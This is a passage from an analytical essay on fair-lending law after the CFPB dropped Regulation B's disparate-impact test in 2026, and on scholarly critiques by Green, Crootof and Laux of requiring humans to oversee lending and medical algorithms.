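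Until 2026, Regulation B also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. Such a practice could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet by means that disadvantaged the group less. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule removing this "effects test", effective July 21. The bureau holds that the Act never provided for the test.

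The microlender's model favoured men because it rewarded spending on online games. Under the old test, a US lender with such a model might have had to show that the input was necessary and that no fairer model would do. Under the new rule, the input is a problem under federal law only if the lender chose it as a stand-in for sex, intending to favour or disadvantage one group, but a classifier can find the pattern without anyone having that intention.

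Lenders would still be unwise to stop comparing error rates for men and women. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act for home loans and under some state laws for other credit. Courts may also reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and the written arguments run until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Rouzer (2026) announced the second on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in that case, so it has a stake in how the law is read.

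### Can people do what these rules assume?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the 2019 loan experiment with Chen, examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be allowed to override the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green objects that all three approaches depend on people being able to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which experiments mostly show they can't do reliably.

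Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public would review both before the algorithm is adopted.

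Green wrote about governments, but the FDA's fourth criterion is open to the same objection. Software can avoid the regulator's checks on medical devices because a clinician is able to review its reasoning and is assumed to catch its errors. The developer doesn't generally have to show that clinicians do catch them. The FDA mentions only that some developers may need to test usability.

One reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people affected and taking responsibility. An applicant may value a hearing even if it leads to no better decisions. This answers part of Green's case, but a law that requires a person for the sake of dignity should require a conversation with the applicant, which a click on a red light doesn't provide.

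Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions to account for that risk. For example, overseers might have to justify their decisions or decide in groups. The lending experiments give this view some support, since evaluators chose better overrides when they saw the model's reasons. They also fit Green's demand for evidence, because only testing could show which arrangement worked.

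Green's argument is weakest against reviews that applicants request. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of a wrong or missing fact. An officer who checks every refusal finds such an error in one file in 20 and may soon stop looking. If 40 of those 50 people and 160 others ask for a review, the officer finds an error in one file in five, and the applicant has usually pointed it out. The customer with the severance payment would have been among the 40, provided the bank told him why it had refused the loan.
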